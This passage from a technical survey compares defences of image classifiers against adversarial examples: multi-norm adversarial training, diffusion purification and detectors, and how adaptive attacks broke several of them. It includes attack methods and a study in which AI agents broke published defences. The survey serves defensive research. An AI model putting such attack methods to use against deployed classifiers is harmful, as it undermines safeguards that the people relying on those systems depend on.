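Croce and Hein improved on this by leaving out ℓ2 attacks altogether. Their reasoning starts with a linear classifier, whose boundary between two classes is flat. If a flat boundary lies outside both the ℓ1 set and the ℓ∞ set, it also lies outside everything between them, so the classifier is robust to more than the union. The largest ℓ2 budget covered is

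ε₂ = ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − α + α²),

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. With 12 for ℓ1 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, ε₂ is about 0.6, which covers the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The union alone would guarantee only 0.22. Neural networks aren't linear, but Croce and Hein found that the rule held roughly in practice.

Extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) trains on either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ attacks in each batch, choosing each type in proportion to the network's recent error rate against it. If the network is failing on 75% of ℓ1 attacks and 50% of ℓ∞ attacks, 60% of the next batches get ℓ1 attacks. E-AT reached 42.4% accuracy on the union of attacks, and each pass through the training data took 160 seconds.

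E-AT can also quickly turn a specialist into a generalist. Croce and Hein trained a very large ℓ∞ specialist, a WideResNet-70-16, for three more passes. Its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks rose from 8.1% to 58.3%, and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6% to 54.3%. This weakens the claim that adding an attack type to a generalist means retraining from scratch, at least when the new type is another ℓp norm.

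Jiang and Singh tried to limit that loss of ℓ∞ robustness. Their method, RAMP, makes an ℓ∞ and an ℓ1 version of each training image. For images that the network still classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack, it penalises any difference between the network's predictions on the two versions. The full loss is

L = L_max + λ·L_KL,

where L_max is the max-training loss for the two types, L_KL measures the difference between the predictions, and λ sets its weight. RAMP also trains a copy of the network on clean images and, layer by layer, mixes in the parts of its weight changes that point in a similar direction to those from adversarial training.

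Starting from the same WideResNet-70-16, RAMP reached 53.3% accuracy on the union for CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞. This appears to be the highest published figure at those budgets. On ImageNet it reached 29.1%, with budgets of 255, 2 and 4/255. RAMP improves only slightly on plain max training when the model is trained from scratch. A ResNet-18 reached 44.6% with RAMP and 44.0% with max training, and results varied by about 0.6 points between runs.

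More recent work has mostly adjusted these methods. *S2O* adds to RAMP a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights, and reports the best union accuracy at two less common sets of budgets. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random choice between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 and changes only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. A ResNet-18 reached a union accuracy of 40.4% with the traditional SGD, 39.3% with the newer Muon and 36.5% with AdamW. The choice of optimiser thus made more difference than the choice between MSD, max training and RAMP did in the earlier tests.

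### Why scores from different papers don't line up

RAMP, the single model, scored 53.3%, and gated batch normalisation scored 48.7%. But RAMP started from a far larger network that had trained on extra images, and the two tests used different attacks, so these scores don't establish that the single model is better.

Budgets alone can change a score by more than 20 points. Jiang and Singh trained ResNet-18 with RAMP at three settings, all with an ℓ1 budget of 12:

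| ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2/255 | 59.1% |
| 0.5 | 8/255 | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 8/255 | 37.1% |

The ranking of methods can also change. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, E-AT reached only 25.5%, while max training reached 35.6%. Croce and Hein's formula predicts E-AT's weakness at this budget, because training on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ should cover an ℓ2 budget of only 0.6.

The choice of test attacks can change a model's score even when the model and budgets stay the same. Maini, Wong and Kolter's MNIST network scored 65.2% when they imitated Tramèr and Boneh's tests, and 58.4% in their own, which used more attacks and restarted each one ten times. Results can also differ when another group repeats a method. Croce and Hein reported 26.7% on ImageNet for a network called XCiT-S trained with E-AT, but Jiang and Singh measured 23.4% for the same combination and budgets. RAMP's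 29.1% was 5.7 points above Jiang and Singh's figure and 2.4 above Croce and Hein's.

The plain average that *Generalist++* calls union robustness can also be far higher than the true union accuracy. For a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, the average is 55.67%, but the true union accuracy can't be above the ℓ∞ score of 46.24%.

*MultiRobustBench* (2023) offers a common leaderboard with nine attack types at 20 strengths each. Most of the attacks are white-box, however, and the paper warns that the results may be inaccurate for models that don't suit such attacks. These models could include a system with a hard switch between specialists.

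### What a single model gives up

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that their models trained against several attack types usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against one. Their proof for a simplified setting supports this finding. On CIFAR-10, the models trained against two types classified every training image correctly under attack but did much worse on new images. They may have memorised the training images because they couldn't learn features that resist both types.

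The table shows how much a recogniser could add by comparing the generalist's union accuracy with the accuracy of the weakest specialist on its own attack type. If a system always picked the right specialist, its union accuracy could not exceed the second figure. The results come from Tramèr and Boneh (the max-training rows for MNIST and for the smaller CIFAR-10 budgets), Maini, Wong and Kolter (MSD), Croce and Hein (ResNet-18 and the large specialist), and Jiang and Singh (RAMP).

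| Task | Generalist | Its union accuracy | Weakest specialist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three norms | Max | 52.4% | 71.8% | 19.4 |
| MNIST, three norms | MSD | 65.2% | 71.8% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 and ℓ1 7.8 | Max | 61.1% | 66.2% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 4/255 and ℓ1 7.8 | MSD | 63.2% | 66.2% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, usual budgets, ResNet-18 | Max | 44.0% | 48.1% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10, usual budgets, WideResNet-70-16 | RAMP | 53.3% | 65.6% | 12.3 |

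On MNIST, a better training method removed about two thirds of the gap, so the original method, not an unavoidable conflict, caused much of it. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, even perfect recognition of the attack type could add only about four points. The ResNet-18 generalist lost far more on ℓ1 attacks, scoring 48.6% to the specialist's 59.5%. But ℓ∞ attacks limited the union accuracy, and the generalist lost only 2.4 points on those.

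The large network is the best case for specialists. Its 12-point gap may be partly due to the short retraining, since nobody in these comparisons trained a generalist of that size from scratch. Still, the gap leaves a recogniser much more room for error on ℓ∞ attacks. If its wrong guesses send those images to the ℓ1 specialist, the recogniser must be right 91% of the time to break even with ResNet-18, by the earlier formula, but only 66% with the large network. For ℓ1 attacks wrongly sent to the ℓ∞ specialist, the threshold is about 80% for both networks. If this pattern holds for other large networks, results from small ones understate what specialists could offer.

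### Specialists as teachers

A defender can also use specialists during training and then discard them. *Mutual Adversarial Training* (Liu, Lau and colleagues, 2021) trains one generalist alongside three specialists, one each for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. After training, the generalist works alone, without a recogniser to identify the attack type.

For an attack of type m, the generalist f₀ learns from the loss

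(1 − α)·L( f₀(x + δₘ), y ) + α·KL( fₘ(x) ‖ f₀(x + δₘ) ).

The first term rewards predicting the correct label, and the second rewards agreement with the specialist fₘ. KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and α sets the balance between the terms. The specialist receives the clean image because an attacked one might make its predictions wrong. Its probabilities carry more information than the label alone. For example, they might show that a picture of a cat looks a little like a dog. The specialists learn from the other networks in the same way.

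The trainer can combine teaching with average training, max training or MSD. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, adding teaching raised union accuracy from 34.9% to 48.0% for max training, from 40.6% to 45.9% for average training, and from 47.0% to 47.7% for MSD. It also raised clean accuracy in all three cases.

The 13-point gain for max training looks less impressive given that Croce and Hein reached 44.0% with max training and no teachers. Liu, Lau and colleagues took their baseline networks from Maini, Wong and Kolter and used a classification loss other than ordinary cross-entropy, which may account for some of the improvement.

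It is also unclear whether the teachers have to specialise in different attacks. In a separate experiment, Liu, Lau and colleagues had two networks teach each other while both trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy rose by seven to eight points under PGD and by about two under the C&W attack. Attack labels could not have contributed to these gains, because the networks trained against only one type. A fair test of the labels would compare three specialist teachers with three teachers each trained on every attack type.

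## The case for cleaning every input without asking what attacked it

Specialists and generalists both need a list of attack types before training starts, because the trainer has to make the attacks. Purification doesn't need one, because a purifier learns from clean images what ordinary pictures look like and makes each input look more like them before it reaches the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, argue that this requires no assumptions about the attack or the classifier. One purifier could therefore protect networks already in use, even against attacks nobody anticipated.

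Earlier purifiers had mostly done worse than adversarial training. Nie and colleagues reported that their purifier, DiffPure, outperformed adversarial training under AutoAttack by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. Against attack types that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on, the lead was up to 36 points. Later tests measured much lower robustness for DiffPure, but the idea behind it is still in use.

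### Adding noise and taking it away again

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can generate new pictures. DiffPure starts from the input instead, and works in two steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise up to a chosen level t. This turns the input x into √α·x + √(1 − α)·z, where z is random noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises.
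2. Run the learned denoising process back from t to zero, and give the result to the classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues chose a noise level of 100 on a scale of 1,000. At that level, the noise schedule in Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) gives an α of about 0.90. The first step multiplies the image, whose pixel values run from −1 to 1, by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 0.06 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attacker can make to any pixel value.

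Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. With enough noise, the two are almost impossible to tell apart, and the denoiser should treat them alike. But Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that the proof does not guarantee that the purified image still shows the same kind of object. A picture of a cat, for example, could come back as an ordinary picture of a dog.

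The purifier may not recover the original image either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes and suggests that they mostly smooth an attack into a weaker, more regular change.

### How much noise to add

Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much erases the content. Nie and colleagues express the second problem as a bound on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x:

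‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C₁ + γ·C₂

Here δ is the attacker's change, γ rises with the noise level, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the noise level, so the last two terms grow with the noise. The bound covers only the harm from noise, while the proof about distributions covers only the benefit, so a designer has to find the best level by experiment.

When Lee and Kim raised the noise level from 30 to 300 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose at first. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same conflict on ImageNet between noise levels of 0.1 and 0.125 of the full scale. When Nguyen and colleagues turned up the noise on a photograph of a panda, a standard purifier first lost details such as the bamboo stick, and eventually the animal's recognisable shape.

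In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in a shopping agent, a vision-language model asked to choose one of five products on a web page. The attacker, who did not know about the purifier, visibly altered the photo of a wrong product, changing each pixel value by up to 64/255.

| Fixed noise level | Accuracy under attack | Points lost on clean pages |
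|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 33.3% | 1.5 |
| 0.175 | 75.0% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 85.0% | 4.0 |

Choosing the noise level brings back some of the attack knowledge that purification was meant to avoid. Lee and Kim note that diffusion models train without adversarial examples, so there is generally no proper way to validate such settings. A designer who tunes the level on ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 makes an assumption about the attacker, although a much looser one than a specialist defense makes.

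### Setting the level for each image

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SSNI, a method that estimates how far each input is from clean data and adds more noise to inputs that are further away. In the paper's example, a classifier labelled a picture of a dog "frog" after purification at noise level 100 and "dog" after purification at level 60.

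The estimate uses the score, which is the direction in which an image would become more probable fastest. The length of this vector, the score norm, tends to be small for ordinary images and large for unusual ones. Sun and colleagues found that it rose steadily as they increased an ℓ∞ attack from zero to 8/255. They average the score over a range of light noise levels, because a version using a single level improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. The main version of SSNI then sets the noise level to

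t(x) = (t* + b) / (1 + exp(−(s − μ)/τ)),

where s is the input's score norm, μ is the average norm of 5,000 clean images, t* is the usual fixed level, τ controls how sharply the level responds, and b lets it rise above t*. With t* at 100, τ at 20 and b at zero, an average clean image gets a level of 50. An image whose norm is 40 above the average gets 88.

SSNI infers the strength of an attack, not its type. It adds the same amount of noise to an ℓ1 attack and an ℓ∞ attack if they have the same score norm, then runs the same denoiser on both. This is closer to telling a classifier the attacker's budget than to choosing a defense that specializes in one attack type.

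SSNI improved accuracy on both clean and attacked images, by amounts that varied with the purifier and dataset. The table gives results under ℓ∞ attack for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and ImageNet at 4/255. GDMP is a purifier that also steers denoising towards the original input.

| Purifier | Clean, fixed level | Clean, SSNI | Attacked, fixed level | Attacked, SSNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 93.3% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
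| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 94.1% | 36.7% | 41.0% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 68.2% | 70.3% | 30.3% | 33.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain of 0.65 points in robust accuracy for DiffPure is about as large as the variation between runs. Sun and colleagues tested 512 images and ran PGD against the whole defence, including the step that sets the noise level. They approximated each gradient by using fewer denoising steps and averaging over 20 random purifications.

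Lin and colleagues found that SSNI's noise estimate can fail. Some of their attacks on the web-shop photos used low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the picture, and these raised the estimated noise level of the altered photo by only about 1%. Against the full set of attacks, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level of 0.175, which lowered accuracy on clean pages by the same amount, kept 75.0%. The test covered 60 pages, and a second test on 273 new pages gave almost the same gap, 17.9 points.

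SSNI still beat a fixed level of 0.048, its own average on the attacked pages, by 23 points. But it gives the photos a level of about 0.078 even when they are clean, which probably explains much of that lead, so the result isn't good evidence that SSNI detected the attack. The failure is less surprising given that others had used score norms to detect adversarial examples, and detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. SSNI failed even though the attackers here didn't know about it.

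A related purifier, Divide-and-Conquer, estimates where to clean and adds extra noise there. When Lin and colleagues removed this step, accuracy under attack fell by 3.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How better tests changed the results

Diffusion purifiers are hard to attack properly. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory, and the random noise gives a different result each time. Many testers used a shortcut called BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this is reasonable for JPEG compression but not for diffusion purifiers, which change even clean images considerably. Nie and colleagues instead recovered the gradient by solving a second equation, which saves memory but is sensitive to numerical error.

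When Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through a shortened denoising process, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 46.8%, and GDMP's from 75.6% to 24.1%. In their tests, AutoAttack, the usual standard for ordinary classifiers, left DiffPure at 63.6% and was weaker than PGD with gradients averaged over many random purifications.

Another problem was that most testers purified the final attacked image only once and recorded the classifier's answer. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that this understates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image again. If the classifier misclassifies one in ten purified copies, an attacker with ten tries has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

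Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in earlier gradient code and scored the purifiers in two ways. Under the worst-case score, the defense fails on an image if any of ten purifications leads to a wrong answer. Under the majority-vote score, the system purifies the image several times and returns the most common label, which makes the attacker's task harder.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | GDMP |
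|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradient methods | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| Direct gradients, Lee and Kim | 46.8% | 24.1% |
| Corrected gradients, worst of ten | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Corrected gradients, majority of ten | 39.5% | 16.8% |
| Low-frequency attack, majority of 128 | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The first four rows use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last three come from Kassis and colleagues, who used 256 images and a larger classifier than Lee and Kim, so the rows aren't exactly comparable.

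Kassis and colleagues also dispute the theory behind purification. The proof that noise removes an attack applies to an ideal denoising process, but the real denoiser is a neural network that an attacker can manipulate. They show that an attack using accurate gradients can make the denoiser produce images that the classifier gets wrong. A defence without a recogniser therefore still gives the attacker a second network to target besides the classifier.

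The low-frequency attack in the last row exploits the kind of noise that purifiers add. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, so it easily masks an attack made of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, but a change spread smoothly over many pixels survives much better. Kassis and colleagues limit the attack by a measure of how different two images look to people, not by an ℓp budget.

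Neither ℓp specialists nor generalists were trained for such changes, and an adversarially trained classifier placed behind DiffPure kept only 0.8% accuracy. But the result weakens the case for purification more, because purification's main claimed advantage was protection against attacks nobody had listed.

### Replies from 2026

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10, using 64 images and averaging three trials. DiffPure and a one-step denoiser both scored 0.0%. AAOpt, an earlier purifier by the same two researchers, scored 85.4%, and their new one, TARO-2-AA, scored 90.1%. Both purifiers clearly did far better than the other two methods, but the gap between them is weak evidence of which is better, because each image counts for 1.6 points and the gap is only about three images.

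TARO adjusts the input repeatedly instead of denoising it once. In each round, it denoises the current image at a high and a low noise level. The high-noise result, c, keeps the overall shape and less of the attack, while the low-noise result, f, keeps more detail but possibly more of the attack. TARO then moves the image towards c + γ(f − c), where γ sets how much detail to restore.

Both purifiers that withstood the low-frequency attack also include a second model, trained on adversarial examples to capture what an attacker's changes tend to look like. Neither purifier has to identify the attack type, but both depend on the attacks used in training. Wesego and Rooshenas give no low-frequency score for plain TARO, which uses only clean data, so the best evidence that a purifier can withstand this attack comes from purifiers that use adversarial examples in training.

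Plain TARO's score also fell in a stricter test, from 88.3% under an ℓ∞ attack that approximated the gradient to 71.1% on 128 images when AutoAttack followed the full process. TARO-2-AA scored 86.9% and 87.5% in the same two tests. Such checks matter for purifiers that work in repeated rounds. The original test of another such purifier, CLIPure, left out part of the gradient and reported accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0% for two versions. When Wesego and Rooshenas included the missing part in the attack, both versions fell to 0.0%.

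TARO's designers say its settings need careful selection for each kind of attack. With γ at 1.5, the plain version kept 87.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but only 69.3% under ℓ2 attacks, so its union accuracy cannot exceed 69.3%. Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two denoised images raised accuracy to 87.8% and 89.1%, respectively. One setting therefore seems to work for both types, at least under the approximate attack.

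NADD, a purifier by Nguyen and colleagues, adds much more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image's content, it pulls the image towards a random point near the input during denoising. The pulling has to stop before denoising ends, or it restores the attack and robust accuracy drops almost to zero. The best stopping point differs between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

On 512 ImageNet images attacked with AutoAttack, NADD reached 44.2% accuracy and took about one second per image, while a purifier designed by Lee and Kim reached 42.2% and took 47 seconds. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 59.5% under ℓ∞ PGD, lower than the 65–66% scored by adversarially trained networks of the same size. NADD scored higher than those networks under AutoAttack, at 71.1% against 61–63%, but Lee and Kim's results suggest that PGD is the better test of a randomised purifier. Nguyen and colleagues report no low-frequency test.

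Lin and colleagues' web-shop results also support adding more noise. When the attacker knew the defence and optimised through it, accuracy with Divide-and-Conquer fell from 87.5% to 57.5%. With a version that added more noise outside the suspected area, accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 80.8%, but this version lost 5.3 points on clean pages instead of 3.0. These figures come from 60 pages, and a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

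## The case that recognition fails against an informed attacker

A recogniser, like a purifier, gives the attacker a second network to target. Both the recogniser and the classifier behind it learn from examples to sort images into categories, and small changes to an image can fool networks trained this way. Critics therefore expect an attacker who knows about the recogniser to target both. Most of their evidence concerns detectors rather than recognisers of attack type.

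### The detectors that fell in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors against three attackers. One did not know a detector existed, one knew how the designers had trained it but not its weights, and one knew everything. All ten detectors failed against the fully informed attacker. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the attacker unaware of them.

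The main trick was to merge the classifier and the detector into one network. For a classifier with ten labels, Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh, "attacked", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · max Z(x).

Here Z(x) holds the classifier's ten scores, and D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm. An alarm makes the eleventh score the highest; otherwise one of the ten ordinary labels scores highest. So any attack that makes this merged network output a particular wrong label has also evaded the detector.

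On MNIST, one detector caught 98% of C&W attacks made without knowledge of it. The merged attack, which targeted the classifier and detector together, succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. A detector that read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier forced the attacker to make changes 34% larger, but they were still invisible. Detectors that were themselves neural networks did worst as a group. Recognisers of attack type may share this weakness, since they are usually neural networks too.

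The best detector ran the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked it knowing how it worked, it still caught 60% of their attacks. They then designed an attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this attack needed changes about five times as large as usual, but people still couldn't see them.

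Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST. The border pixels of its digit images are almost always black, and standard attacks brighten them slightly. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, just as an attacker who rotates an image can avoid black corners. On CIFAR-10, this detector found no difference between clean and attacked images.

### Later detectors

Several of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 were detectors. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), by Roth and colleagues, proposed one that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores shift. The paper claimed that it detected 71% of ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

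The detector relied on side effects of two attack algorithms. PGD makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong label, while C&W stops as soon as the label changes, so a little noise can change it back. An attacker can avoid both effects. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary image from another class and altered the input until its scores matched those of the ordinary image. One version of the detector then caught only 17% of attacks, and none once the attack also accounted for the noise. A recogniser of attack type may have more reliable clues, because an ℓ1 or ℓ∞ budget rules out some changes whichever algorithm the attacker uses.

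Adversarial training makes detectors harder to fool, but not hard enough to withstand an informed attacker. Another of the thirteen defences used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class. The robust accuracy of its better version fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked four standard detectors directly. The detectors accepted 97–100% of the images that had fooled the classifier. The researchers then trained a second network, a verifier, on attacks aimed at both it and the classifier. The verifier rejects an input if it gives too little probability to the classifier's answer. It still accepted 51–57% of successful ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, while rejecting about 5% of clean images. In one test, a verifier trained without these attacks accepted 99.8%.

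The verifier was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, and it accepted about 96% of successful ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. The size of the ℓ2 budget explains at least part of this. It was 3.0, while an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 size of at most about 1.7. Even so, a detector hardened against one attack type may be weak against other types too.

These results are also relevant to the claim that an attacker can't fool both the recogniser and a specialist with the same small change. In the 2017 tests, fooling a second network often took little additional change to the input. But the classifiers in those tests had no adversarial training, so an attacker could fool them with changes far too small to notice. Fooling an adversarially trained specialist takes a larger change, which leaves less room to fool the recogniser as well, and the 2017 results don't show how much less.

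### How a good detector becomes a good classifier

Tramèr (2022) gives a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A robust detector can be turned into a classifier that is robust to changes half as large, so anyone who claims robust detection is also claiming that such a classifier is possible.

Call a detector robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

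- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x.

Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The new classifier receives only x̂. It searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

1. **The search succeeds.** The clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector accepts it. There is always at least one image to find.
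2. **The label is right.** The search may find a different image, x′. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. Within that distance of x, the detector never accepts an image and gives it a wrong label. Since it accepted x′, its label for x′ must be the label of x.

The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε, and needs no extra training data. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

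The classifier is far too slow to use. On a CIFAR-10 image with 8-bit colours, a search radius of 4/255 allows up to nine settings for each of 3,072 values. That gives up to 9^3,072 possible images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search would be faster but might miss the accepted images.

Tramèr also proves the reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε, which rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. So if computing time is ignored, letting a defender reject inputs at most doubles the perturbation size it can withstand. Results for defences with mathematically guaranteed robustness are close to this doubling. On CIFAR-10, one classifier guarantees 39% accuracy at 4/255, and one detector guarantees 37% at 8/255.

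### Checking published claims

Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robustness, since adversarially trained networks can already classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack. So although the classifier implied by a detector may take unlimited time, that alone probably would not make it much more robust than practical ones. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known, either its designers have made a breakthrough without noticing or their test attacks were too weak. This argument is a judgement about current methods and not part of the proof.

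Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Most of the designers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks. The table gives six of the comparisons.

| Dataset and attack on the detector | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 at 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
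| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

The MNIST claim can't be right, because a perturbation budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could turn one into the other. Tramèr describes all 12 implied classifiers as far beyond the best known, but a few of the margins are small, such as 7% against 5%.

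The check did not flag the detectors with claimed results of 66% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the first, *The Odds are Odd*, to detecting nothing, so a detector can pass the check and still be useless.

The proof also counts rejecting an attacked image as a success, regardless of the consequences for the user. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that rejection can do harm, which an attacker can force on the defender. If a driver-assistance system rejects an image of a slightly altered stop sign, it avoids a wrong answer but still doesn't warn the driver.

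The link between detection and classification is weaker for tasks with many right answers, such as writing text. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) uses different definitions and proves that detecting attacks and answering correctly despite them are equivalent for classification. Under cryptographic assumptions, it also constructs a generative task in which a defender can answer correctly but cannot detect the attacks. A later version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), explains that a related proof for classifiers doesn't carry over to generative tasks because it relies on one of two classifiers being wrong when their labels differ, whereas two different texts can both be good answers.

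### What this means for recognisers of attack type

Tramèr doesn't discuss recognisers of attack type, so we have to infer how the argument applies to them. That depends on what the system does with the recogniser's guess.

If a system rejects every input that its recogniser doesn't identify as "clean", it is a detector and the check applies. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 then implies that a slow classifier can reach 90% at 4/255, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 79%. The recogniser's ability to name the attack makes no difference, because the proof uses only the label and the decision to accept or reject.

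When there are several attack types, the check works on one type at a time. A claim of 60% union accuracy implies at least 60% accuracy on each type alone, which a reader can compare with the best classifier for that type at half the budget. The proof doesn't directly give one classifier for the whole union, because if the attacker used half the ℓ∞ budget and the search then used half the ℓ1 budget, the image it found could lie outside both sets on which the detector was robust. To search the right region, the slow classifier would have to know the attack type.

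PROTECTOR and gated batch normalisation only route inputs, and always return a label. A recogniser g and its specialists therefore form a single ordinary classifier, which gives image x the label that specialist number g(x) chooses. Turning detectors into classifiers adds nothing to what we know about such a system. Limits that hold for every classifier also hold for it, including the conflict between attack types that Tramèr and Boneh proved in a simplified setting. A recogniser uses only the image, so it can't escape these limits as an oracle can, by supplying information that may not be in the image.

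This objection to routing is weaker than the history of detectors might suggest. Today's generalists may not have reached the limits on classifiers, and a recogniser with specialists could be a good way to get closer to them. A routing mistake also does less damage than a missed detection if the image goes to another hardened network. The exception is a system that sends images it labels clean to a network with no adversarial training. An attacker who gets an adversarial image labelled clean then faces almost no defence, and the broken detectors show how easy it can be to get that label.

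### Attackers who know less

Defenders can reply that few real attackers know everything about a system. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) studies whether nine defences that fail against fully informed attackers still help against weaker ones. Tramèr and colleagues give little weight to the weakest version of this reply, writing that "defending against a naïve attacker is not hard".

Keeping the weights secret makes an attack harder, but the detector may add little to that difficulty. In one of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attacker trained a copy of the defended network on different images, attacked the copy, and used the resulting images on the real network. These images succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3. Without the detector, the same method needed a change of 5.1. An attacker with the weights needed only 2.26 with the detector and 2.05 without it. Secrecy therefore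 more than doubled the necessary change, while the detector increased it by 4% when the weights were secret and 10% when they were known.

The copy in that test was unusually good because it had the same design and similar training data. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that success depends heavily on how similar the two networks are. A defender who also hides the design and the data may therefore be safer than the MNIST result suggests.

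Some defences are meant for an informed attacker. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) make the algorithm public but keep a key secret, and do not claim to resist an attacker who has the key. *Fraternal Twins* (2017) describes how a service can watch for an unusual number of queries near the boundary between two answers, a sign that someone is trying to map that boundary. This works only if the attacker has to query the service.

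The reply applies best to a hosted image filter that returns only a label and limits how often each customer can query it. It also applies to a filter that mostly faces unmodified, downloaded attack tools, and to an analyst sorting past attacks. It doesn't apply to a model with public weights, or to one inside a phone or car that an attacker can buy and take apart. It may not apply to a hosted service either if attackers can open many accounts, or if a successful attack is worth months of work.

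Informed attacks are also getting easier. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the papers and code for published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. The best agent broke 21% of the real-world implementations, and a later version of the paper reports that a group of agents broke 37%. The agents in the first version used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Current models are far more capable, so the share is probably higher now. An attacker who has a defence's code may no longer need to be an expert to design an attack for it.

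## What being told the attack would be worth

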